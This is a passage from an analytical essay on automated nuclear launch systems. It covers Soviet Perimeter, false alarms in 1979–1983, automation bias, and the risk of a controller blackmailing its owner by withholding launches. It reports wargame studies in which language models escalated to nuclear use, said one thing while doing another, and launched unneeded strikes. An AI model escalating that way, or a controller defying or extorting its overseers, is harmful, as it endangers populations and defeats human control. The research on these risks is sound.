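The present condition of Russia's Dead Hand system is uncertain. Timoshenko wrote that Russia took it off duty in June 1995 at American insistence. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in November 2018 that it was working and "even improved". Both may be right if Russia retired only the older silo-based rockets, since Blair had already reported others on mobile launchers. Yesin also pointed out the system's main limitation, that it can launch only the missiles that survive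 the first strike. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand online.

### American rockets that only carried the message

During the Cold War the United States had command rockets too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System used Minuteman missiles with radio payloads to broadcast a launch order if other links failed. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that someone still had to decide to use it. The rockets would not have launched if everyone with the authority to order retaliation had died.

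The American system therefore added a route for orders but did not add or replace a controller. If Podvig's book is right that Perimeter is now a reserve communication channel, the Russian system has come to resemble the American one.

### North Korea's law

A law North Korea adopted in 2022 confirms that Kim Jong Un alone decides on the use of its nuclear weapons. Under the law, if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the strike is to follow a plan decided in advance, and the clause is meant to deter the kind of decapitation attack that US and South Korean forces have rehearsed.

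The word "automatically" in the North Korean law could refer to an order telling officers to fire if headquarters goes silent, since the clause mentions no sensors or computers. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, reads the clause as a possible sign that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed, which would be predelegation. The law also creates a command organisation to assist Kim, but its role is likely to be nominal, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*. There is no public evidence of a North Korean counterpart to Perimeter, with its sensors, bunker crew and command rockets.

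North Korea at least avoided the Soviet mistake of keeping the threat secret. With the payoffs used earlier, even a one in ten chance that the clause would work as written should deter an attacker.

The law's wording is itself a risk because the command system only has to be "in danger", not destroyed, to trigger retaliation. American air campaigns usually begin with strikes on command systems, so a conventional war could meet this condition on its first night. Analysts quoted in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* warned that delegating authority in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

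### The proposal for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that the United States might need its own automated system because the time available for a decision was shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with about half an hour for a land-based ballistic missile. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape radar altogether, and an enemy could use them to destroy command links before the main attack.

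They considered three other ways out and found drawbacks in each:

- The United States could build forces able to ride out a surprise attack, for example by moving its missiles onto roads and railways. It would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before it responded.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Lowther and McGiffin called this "antithetical to American values" but possibly better than destruction.
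- It could place fast or stealthy missiles near its adversaries, so that they had as little time as Americans did and might agree to arms control. This would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

Under their fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and AI would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They acknowledged that this went further than Perimeter because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat. They were more tentative than their title, writing that AI was "no panacea", that nuclear war offers no repeated games for it to learn from, and that their main concern was the shortage of time, whichever solution the country chose.

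The number of American deaths is a weaker objection to riding out an attack than it seems, because launching faster would not stop the warheads already on their way. It would save American lives only if it destroyed weapons that the enemy had not yet fired.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) sets out a more detailed design. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the response chosen for the closest scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy so.

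Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so they would face the decision for the first time during an attack. Working through scenarios in peacetime, as they propose, would help even a president who never used the automatic setting.

They also say that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. That is true in manual mode. In automatic mode, the president has already chosen how to respond to an attack, but the machine decides whether an attack is under way and of what kind. It is therefore a controller, because its finding leads to a launch without anyone's further agreement.

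Their main safeguard is to have several algorithms of different designs assess the data, and to call in a person if they disagree. This should prevent many false launches, provided that the algorithms don't make the same errors. But each disagreement brings back the delay that the system was supposed to remove. With the error rates used earlier for three independent controllers, the algorithms would disagree in about one real attack in seven. The president would then have to decide the hardest cases with less time than before.

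### The replies

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the premise that Russia's new weapons leave the American president less time to respond. He argued that Russia designed them mainly to get past American missile defences. The Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over a long flight it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports, but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien conceded that cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, but they could also do that during the Cold War.

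His other main objection was that the system could not rely on its data. An adversary has an incentive to feed false information to American sensors before a crisis, and once fighting starts it will attack the sensors and the networks that connect them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat the world's best players at Go. O'Brien replied that a Go player can always see where the stones are. His doubts about whether software could cope with ambiguity applied to the systems of 2019, and AI has improved enormously since. But a more capable system would still lack the data that a destroyed radar never sent, and it would still need a rule for what to do when its data stopped arriving.

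O'Brien did want automation in intelligence work. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis, during which American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that connected such reports quickly could have alerted them to possible nuclear warheads there. For the decapitation problem itself, O'Brien preferred cheaper measures, including mobile command posts, British-style letters of last resort on submarines and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft.

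*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters 2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes a similar division of labour. Peters opposes letting a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how adversaries would react to its plans. He imagines asking a model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several.

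Figures like these would be very hard to check, because no one has a record of Chinese responses to such attacks, and a single crisis could not show whether the true chance of a strike on Hawaii had been 2 percent or 10 percent. A commander might still choose the attack because 2 percent looked tolerable. Peters's use of AI is nonetheless much safer than automatic launch, because planners considering a conventional strike would usually have hours or days to question the model's answer.

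## Mistaken launch and the judgement of people and machines

Warning systems have several times reported missile attacks that were not happening. Enough is known about the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 to work out what an automatic controller would have done in each case.

### Two American false alarms

In the summer of 1980 the chairman of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate a series of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three stages of review. The first was a "missile display conference", in which officers at four command posts compared what the sensors had detected. If the head of NORAD thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people and started precautions to help the forces survive. The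 third stage, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

At the first stage, officers held thousands of routine conferences, as well as 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in those 18 months reached the second stage. One came from a falling rocket body that looked on radar like a submarine-launched missile, one from simulated data and one from a faulty chip. The fourth came after Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the predicted impact area of one looked unusual.

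Simulated data caused the alarm of 9 November 1979. At about three in the morning, the military assistant William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems were not reporting any launches. This account comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later CIA director, who heard it from Brzezinski.

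The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents that quotes Gates, gives firmer evidence about the machines. Test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into NORAD's live warning display, and the same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off without him aboard. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

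The chip failed seven months later. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions required it on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles too.

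Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing. Some of them fed the command posts directly, so officers could compare the raw reports with NORAD's processed version.
- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

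NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A 46-cent circuit was replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own staff could not see this because they had no display of what their computer was sending. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, but the false attack appeared again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

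Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, which seems right, since the review never reached the president. They were less sure that the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was more worried, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. It was quite possible for a test to coincide, since the launch from the Kuril Islands came only eleven weeks before the chip failed.

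### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch. His monitors eventually showed five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that the month was tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Less than five minutes after the alert began, Petrov judged it false, largely on a guess.

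No Soviet counterpart to the Senate report is public, so the story comes mainly from what Petrov told journalists years later. He knew the satellite system had flaws. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he also said that his briefings had taught him to expect a massive attack, and that ground radars showed no missiles.

Of these three reasons, his knowledge that the system was unreliable may have been the strongest. Five missiles were too few to destroy the Soviet arsenal, but they could have been an unauthorised launch or an attack on the leadership in Moscow. The radars could detect missiles only above the horizon, so they would probably have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either.

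The satellite, Cosmos 1382, had picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds. An analysis on armscontrol.ru, a Russian arms control site, explains that clouds usually scatter sunlight, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce the background light, but in this alignment the angle increased it. The program that should have filtered out such reflections did not.

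Petrov rejected a report, not an order to launch, and he had no authority to launch anything himself. The General Staff might have waited for the radars whatever he told them, so it is impossible to know whether he prevented a war. According to RFE/RL, his superiors praised him after questioning him, then later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

### What an automatic controller would have done

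If a machine had been in sole control during each incident, programmed to launch as soon as a set rule was met, whether it launched would have depended on the rule.

| Rule for launching | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main warning display shows any missiles | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| The main warning display shows at least 100 missiles | Launch | Launch | No launch |
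| Satellites and radars, read directly, both report an attack | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| Sensors detect nuclear explosions and the lines to the leadership are dead | No launch | No launch | No launch |

The second rule uses Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles. It would have worked in his case but failed in two American false alarms, which showed large attacks. According to the National Security Archive, the June message showed first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles.

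The third rule handles all three incidents, but only if the machine reads the sensors directly. A simulated attack can imitate satellite and radar reports at the same time. If the machine had taken both from NORAD's computer in November 1979, it might have counted one piece of test software as two independent confirmations. The training launch of March 1980 is also a problem for this rule because the missiles were real. A second sensor could have correctly confirmed them, but somebody still had to judge where they were going and why.

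Requiring two kinds of sensor also makes it easier for an attacker to prevent retaliation. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts soon after launch. A machine that needed a radar report might then wait for a report from a radar that had been destroyed. The fourth rule, Perimeter's, does not depend on warning data, but a single accidental explosion could satisfy it.

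A good rule is easy to write after a failure, but the officers in June 1980 had no list of known errors that included random twos in the missile counts. They looked for another explanation because the reported attack made no sense.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that, on average, a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and a convincing false alarm once in 10 years, and that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks. Over 1,000 years, it would produce an average of 100 false alarms and 0.99 genuine ones. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is therefore 0.99/100.99, or about 1 percent.

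A machine that launched on every alarm would start a war by mistake once in 10 years. Adding a reviewer who rejects 95 percent of false alarms, and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of real ones, would reduce mistaken launches to one in 200 years. If the reviewer accepted half of the alarms without checking them, 52.5 percent of false alarms would lead to a launch (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), causing a mistaken launch about every 20 years.

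| Who decides | Mistaken launches | Real attacks answered |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | One in 10 years | 99 percent |
| Reviewer who judges every alarm | One in 200 years | 94 percent |
| Reviewer who defers half the time | About one in 20 years | 97 percent |

Deferring makes a failure to retaliate slightly less likely. But real attacks are so rare in this example that deferring leads to only one more answered attack in about 40,000 years, while causing an extra mistaken launch every 21 years. Even among the alarms that the careful reviewer accepts, about five in six would still be false.

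The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of an attack. Suppose that in a crisis the chance rises to 1 percent in a single week, while false alarms remain as rare as before. An alarm that week would be genuine about 84 percent of the time. A machine with a fixed rule would treat it like an alarm in a quiet year, while officers would take the crisis into account. That helps only if they estimate the danger soundly. Frightened officers who put the weekly risk at 1 percent when it was 0.01 percent would think an alarm about 84 percent likely to be genuine when the correct figure was about 5 percent.

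### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. (This is Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, not Herman Kahn.)

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. In the easier trials, where they could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent.

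Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. If the reviewer in the earlier example deferred that often, a mistaken launch would happen about once every 78 years at the cadets' rate and once every 45 years at the civilians' rate, compared with once every 200 years if the reviewer never deferred. Recognising aircraft is a different task from judging a missile warning, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that even occasional deference could make mistaken launches much more frequent.

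The cadets also seemed to have better reasons for trusting an adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had a record of extensive testing, while it made little difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person. West Point's teaching about AI may explain these results, but the experiment could not show this. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were not randomly assigned to attend the academy.

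Kahn and colleagues also classed about 45 percent of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice, which probably overstates the distrust. They analysed about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total, so the figure seems to include trials in which people had answered correctly at the start and had nothing to change.

The experiment probably made independent judgement easier by requiring participants to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer in a warning centre usually sees the machine's alarm first. The experiment also did not test whether people would notice a threat that the machine had missed.

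### Language models in simulated crises

If an AI system advised a president, its own tendencies might influence the decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could announce one action and take another.

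At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning weapons for use on the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear threats, but the paper also gives it for tactical use. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that was escalated to all-out war by the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

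GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

Nobody appears to have rerun Payne's game with later models. Two other tests included GPT-5.2 and gave very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise one side in the last round of a game in which launching wins at once and the enemy cannot retaliate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models to choose among five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use, in 76 crisis scenarios written by experts.

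| Test | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17 percent of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | All games |
| Touchent, in English | All runs, even when its side was already winning |
| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2 percent of answers |

Part of this gap arises because one study counts whole games and another counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, 48 percent of games would include it. A chance of about 9 percent per decision would produce Payne's 95 percent.

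The rest probably comes from the set-up. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The AI players found ways out of the crisis twice, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers gave that side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves, so they could not tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

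*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and models don't see the private discussions in which officials express their doubts. If this explanation is right, better training material might help, whereas League and Dawson's results suggest that the problem lies in the instructions.

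Small changes in the instructions can change how often a model launches. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched an unnecessary strike in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the prompt was in English, telling the model to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while telling it to write the analysis in Japanese gave a rate of 37 percent. Several other models launched nearly every time in every language. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the high rates also depend on that framing.

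A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A government that gave such a model sole control would leave part of the decision to chance.

There is little evidence yet about the newest models. In an informal test for *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whether to launch a conventional strike that would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the victims were Chinese and in none when they were American. Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so test results from one version may not hold for another.

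No model in these tests had to judge whether an alarm was genuine. A deployed warning system would have real sensor data, different instructions and probably a different model, so Payne's 95 percent does not estimate how often it would launch by mistake. The tests are more useful for finding ways a model can fail. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that they should be used this way, and that no wargame with language models should guide military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit.

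### What AI could add to a warning

People also make fatal mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. A machine in Petrov's bunker would not have been tired or afraid, and another officer in his place might have guessed differently.

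Software could have made most of the checks that showed the June 1980 warning was false. In seconds, it can compare displays, check whether the numbers are plausible and look for matching sensor reports. After the incident, NORAD added programs that checked each outgoing message against the original data. Soviet programmers also rewrote their filter after 1983. Modern AI might spot a fault that nobody had thought to write a rule for, which older software could not do.

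AI could also combine more sources. In the earlier example, suppose radar wrongly confirms a false satellite alarm only one time in 100 and detects 99 percent of real attacks. If the system raises an alarm only when both satellite and radar report an attack, false alarms fall to one in 1,000 years, and the chance that an alarm is genuine rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. But if a shared computer produces both reports in one out of ten false satellite alarms, as NORAD's might have done in 1979, the chance that an alarm is genuine is only about 8 percent.

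These gains could tempt a government to do without the reviewer. Suppose AI cut convincing false alarms from one every 10 years to one every 100. If officers then accepted every alarm, a mistaken launch would happen once every 100 years, twice as often as under the old system with a careful reviewer. The AI would have to cut false alarms to a twentieth of their old rate to make up for the lost review. Officers may well become less careful as the machine improves, since earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

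AI therefore reduces error most reliably when it gives people evidence they can check. It can look for faulty equipment, search for innocent explanations such as a reflection or a training launch, and warn earlier so that officers have more time. It could also give a second opinion, provided officers record their own judgement first, as the cadets did.

A machine removes the independent check when it triggers the launch or decides which data the reviewer may see. A single score that merges the satellite and radar reports can have the same effect. Officers in 1980 could tell that NORAD's processed picture was wrong because they also had the direct reports, and a display reading "94 percent likely" would have hidden the contradiction. Showing reviewers all the data does not fully solve the problem. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a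 nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis.

A government could also let AI reject alarms but never confirm them. If the AI and the officer each rejected 95 percent of false alarms independently, and a launch required both to accept the alarm, mistaken launches would fall to one in 4,000 years. However, the AI could then block a launch alone, and the share of real attacks answered would fall from 94 to 89 percent. If the officer copied the AI's verdict, mistaken launches would return to one in 200 years.

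## When the controller is seized or refuses to obey

A controller can act against the state it serves, which this section calls its owner, and this is worse than an honest mistake. Coup plotters, an insider or a hacker may seize the controller's position. The controller itself may also refuse to launch when its owner orders retaliation, or launch when its owner has forbidden it.

### Why the power to withhold is enough for blackmail

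A controller that can block a launch by itself has power over its owner even if it never fires a weapon. If it refused to pass on an order to retaliate, it would disarm the state as effectively as a successful decapitation strike. The state is just as exposed if the controller has already made a deal with an enemy to refuse.

In the earlier example, the attacker gained 10 if its victim did not retaliate and lost 100 if the victim did, so it would pay the controller almost 10 for a certain refusal. If the victim would lose 100 in the attack, it would pay up to 100 to keep the controller loyal. The victim can therefore outbid the attacker, but the controller keeps its veto and can ask to be paid again next year. It may want a promotion, an amnesty or a change of policy instead of money.

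Selling a refusal to the enemy is harder, because the attacker could lose its cities if the controller is lying. With these payoffs, buying a refusal for 5 is worthwhile only if the attacker is more than 95 percent sure that nobody will retaliate. An officer's offer might be a trap. The controller could make the offer more believable by openly ignoring an order during an exercise, but that would also frighten its owner.

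A controller who can launch alone can threaten to start a war. A human controller's threat is hard to believe because a launch would bring retaliation on the controller's own country. A threat to withhold a launch is easier to believe because the controller only has to do nothing.

If three people share control, an enemy trying to prevent a launch has to bribe as many of them as it would otherwise have to kill. That number ranges from one, if all three must agree to a launch, to three, if any of them can launch alone.

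An officer may also refuse out of conscience. Kavka's moral leader had conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and an officer could reach the same conclusion. But an enemy who can predict the refusal gains as much as if the officer were corrupt.

### Who held the Soviet briefcases in August 1991

Soviet officials knew about this danger. Before the August 1991 coup, a defence ministry spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that nuclear weapons in unauthorised hands would allow blackmail. The defence minister was one of the coup plotters.

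Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated testimony that prosecutors took from the officers. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. The three duty officers with his *Cheget* sat in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August they lost every line except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange. Minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that the president knew. The KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the president's telephones and had cut them off.

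In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that connected the president to the nuclear forces. He heard about the failure soon after five, asked someone to look into it and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev doubted this explanation, because he had just heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee was running the country. His superior ordered the briefcase back to Moscow, but needed the KGB's permission before Boldyrev could telephone the officers who looked after it. The officers erased the briefcase's memory and flew back that evening in the president's plane.

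The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also had briefcases. Tsypkin counts both as supporters of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected its report that Moiseyev had supported it, because nobody had established that he did. Under the succession rules Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, the plotters' figurehead, should have received a back-up briefcase, but there is no evidence that he got one.

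The plotters never gained control of the weapons. According to Tsypkin, the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed and reportedly agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow also deactivated the two remaining briefcases. Moiseyev took the credit, telling an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and blocked the politicians out.

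Witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union could still have retaliated. Boldyrev testified that nobody could command the forces without the president's terminal. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president, and the prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the generals had been in control. The Moscow Times distinguishes the codes that authorise a launch, which the briefcases could send, from those that physically enable it, which the military held. Probably Boldyrev was describing the official procedure and Maslyukov was describing what the generals could do in practice.

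If so, Gorbachev could neither launch nor block a launch alone even before the coup. The plotters removed him from the decision by cutting his telephone lines, but they could not take his place because other people had the enabling codes and preferred to wait and see who won. This was fortunate, but it meant that a few commanders were deciding for themselves whose orders counted. Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control on 2 September and was not reassured, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2021).

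Tsypkin thinks the technical barriers worked and the weakness was political. The General Staff let the KGB break the chain of command because its officers had learned over decades to fear the KGB. Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and Vladimir Putin put the president's guards and telephones under a service that answers only to him. That makes a repeat of Foros harder, unless the plotters come from that service.

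### Missiles that Ukraine held and Russia could fire

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had 176 Soviet intercontinental missiles, with 1,240 warheads, and 44 long-range bombers. It had also recently held almost 2,900 shorter-range nuclear weapons. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) calls this the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Only Moscow could fire the missiles, but they were on Ukrainian soil, and Ukraine soon paid and housed the troops who looked after them.

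Officially, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had to agree on any use of the former Soviet nuclear weapons, but in practice Yeltsin and a Russian marshal had launch authority. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency. By 1993, orders from Moscow went through a headquarters in the Ukrainian city of Vinnitsa, whose commander had instructions to telephone the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, for approval. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Wants Own Finger on Nuclear Button* (1993) reported that nothing physically prevented the commander, who had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine, from ignoring Kravchuk's answer.

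Ukrainian legislators feared that a hostile government in Moscow would fire the missiles and that the United States would retaliate against Ukraine. Some wanted a real veto, either by putting electronic barriers on the lines from Moscow or by dumping sand on the silos. A Ukrainian designer of guidance systems had already told Kravchuk that engineers could not add a "blocking button" to the command system without Russian consent. One legislator thought that even blocking a launch from Ukraine's own territory would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its non-nuclear members to control nuclear weapons.

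Ukraine's real power was that it could keep the weapons where they were. In February 1992 Kravchuk stopped sending the shorter-range weapons to Russia, and resumed in April after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainians help verify their destruction. Ukraine bargained over the long-range missiles until 1994. In exchange for the missiles, it received reactor fuel to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, recognition that the weapons were its own to give up, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders.

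Ukraine could not fire the nuclear weapons it held, but it got concessions by withholding them. The American scholar John Mearsheimer had expected Ukraine to keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. Sinovets and Budjeryn found no sign that its leaders seriously considered this. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to build what it lacked fairly quickly. But Budjeryn points out in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022) that missiles with a range of 10,000 kilometres or more were poorly suited to deterring a neighbour.

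Ukraine could bargain with its warheads only once. The last of them left by 1996, so Ukraine had nothing more to withhold when Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Budjeryn still thinks Ukraine was right to give up the weapons. A controller that keeps its veto after every payment would be in a much stronger position than Ukraine was.

### Schlesinger's instruction

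An official can also create a veto that the law does not provide for. In the summer of 1974, President Nixon was about to lose office over the Watergate scandal and was drinking heavily, according to a press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016). His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the military to check with him before acting on certain White House orders.

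Accounts differ about which orders he meant. In Blair's version, the Pentagon had to contact Schlesinger or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. Schlesinger himself recalled a broader instruction. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, quotes him as saying that any White House order that had not come through him was "to be sent to me directly and not to be acted upon".

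His statement does not mention Kissinger, who would have been an odd substitute. By June 1974 the two men were on such bad terms that Schlesinger had told his staff to accept no guidance from the State Department. The accounts also differ on the date, as Blair implies that the instruction came before October 1973, while the official history puts it in Nixon's last days.

No law gave the defence secretary a veto over the president, and the press account calls the instruction "completely extralegal". Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, thought the instruction "inexcusable" and resented the suggestion that commanders might have joined in something illegal. Schlesinger replied that he had been protecting the chain of command.

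Nobody knows whether the instruction would have worked. It would have required a duty officer to hold back a valid presidential order on Schlesinger's word. If officers had applied it during a real Soviet attack, Schlesinger could have blocked retaliation by himself, and so could anyone who killed him or cut his telephone line. Deterrence did not suffer as long as Moscow was unaware of the instruction, but Schlesinger told reporters about it within two weeks of Nixon's departure.

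Officials had also bypassed Nixon to raise the readiness of nuclear forces. In October 1973 they feared that the Soviet Union would send troops to help the Arab states fighting Israel. While Nixon slept, Kissinger, Schlesinger and a few others put US nuclear forces on their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis. Blair, on duty in Montana, took out his launch keys and codes and waited for an order to fire, unaware that the president had not ordered the alert.

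### Insiders and hackers

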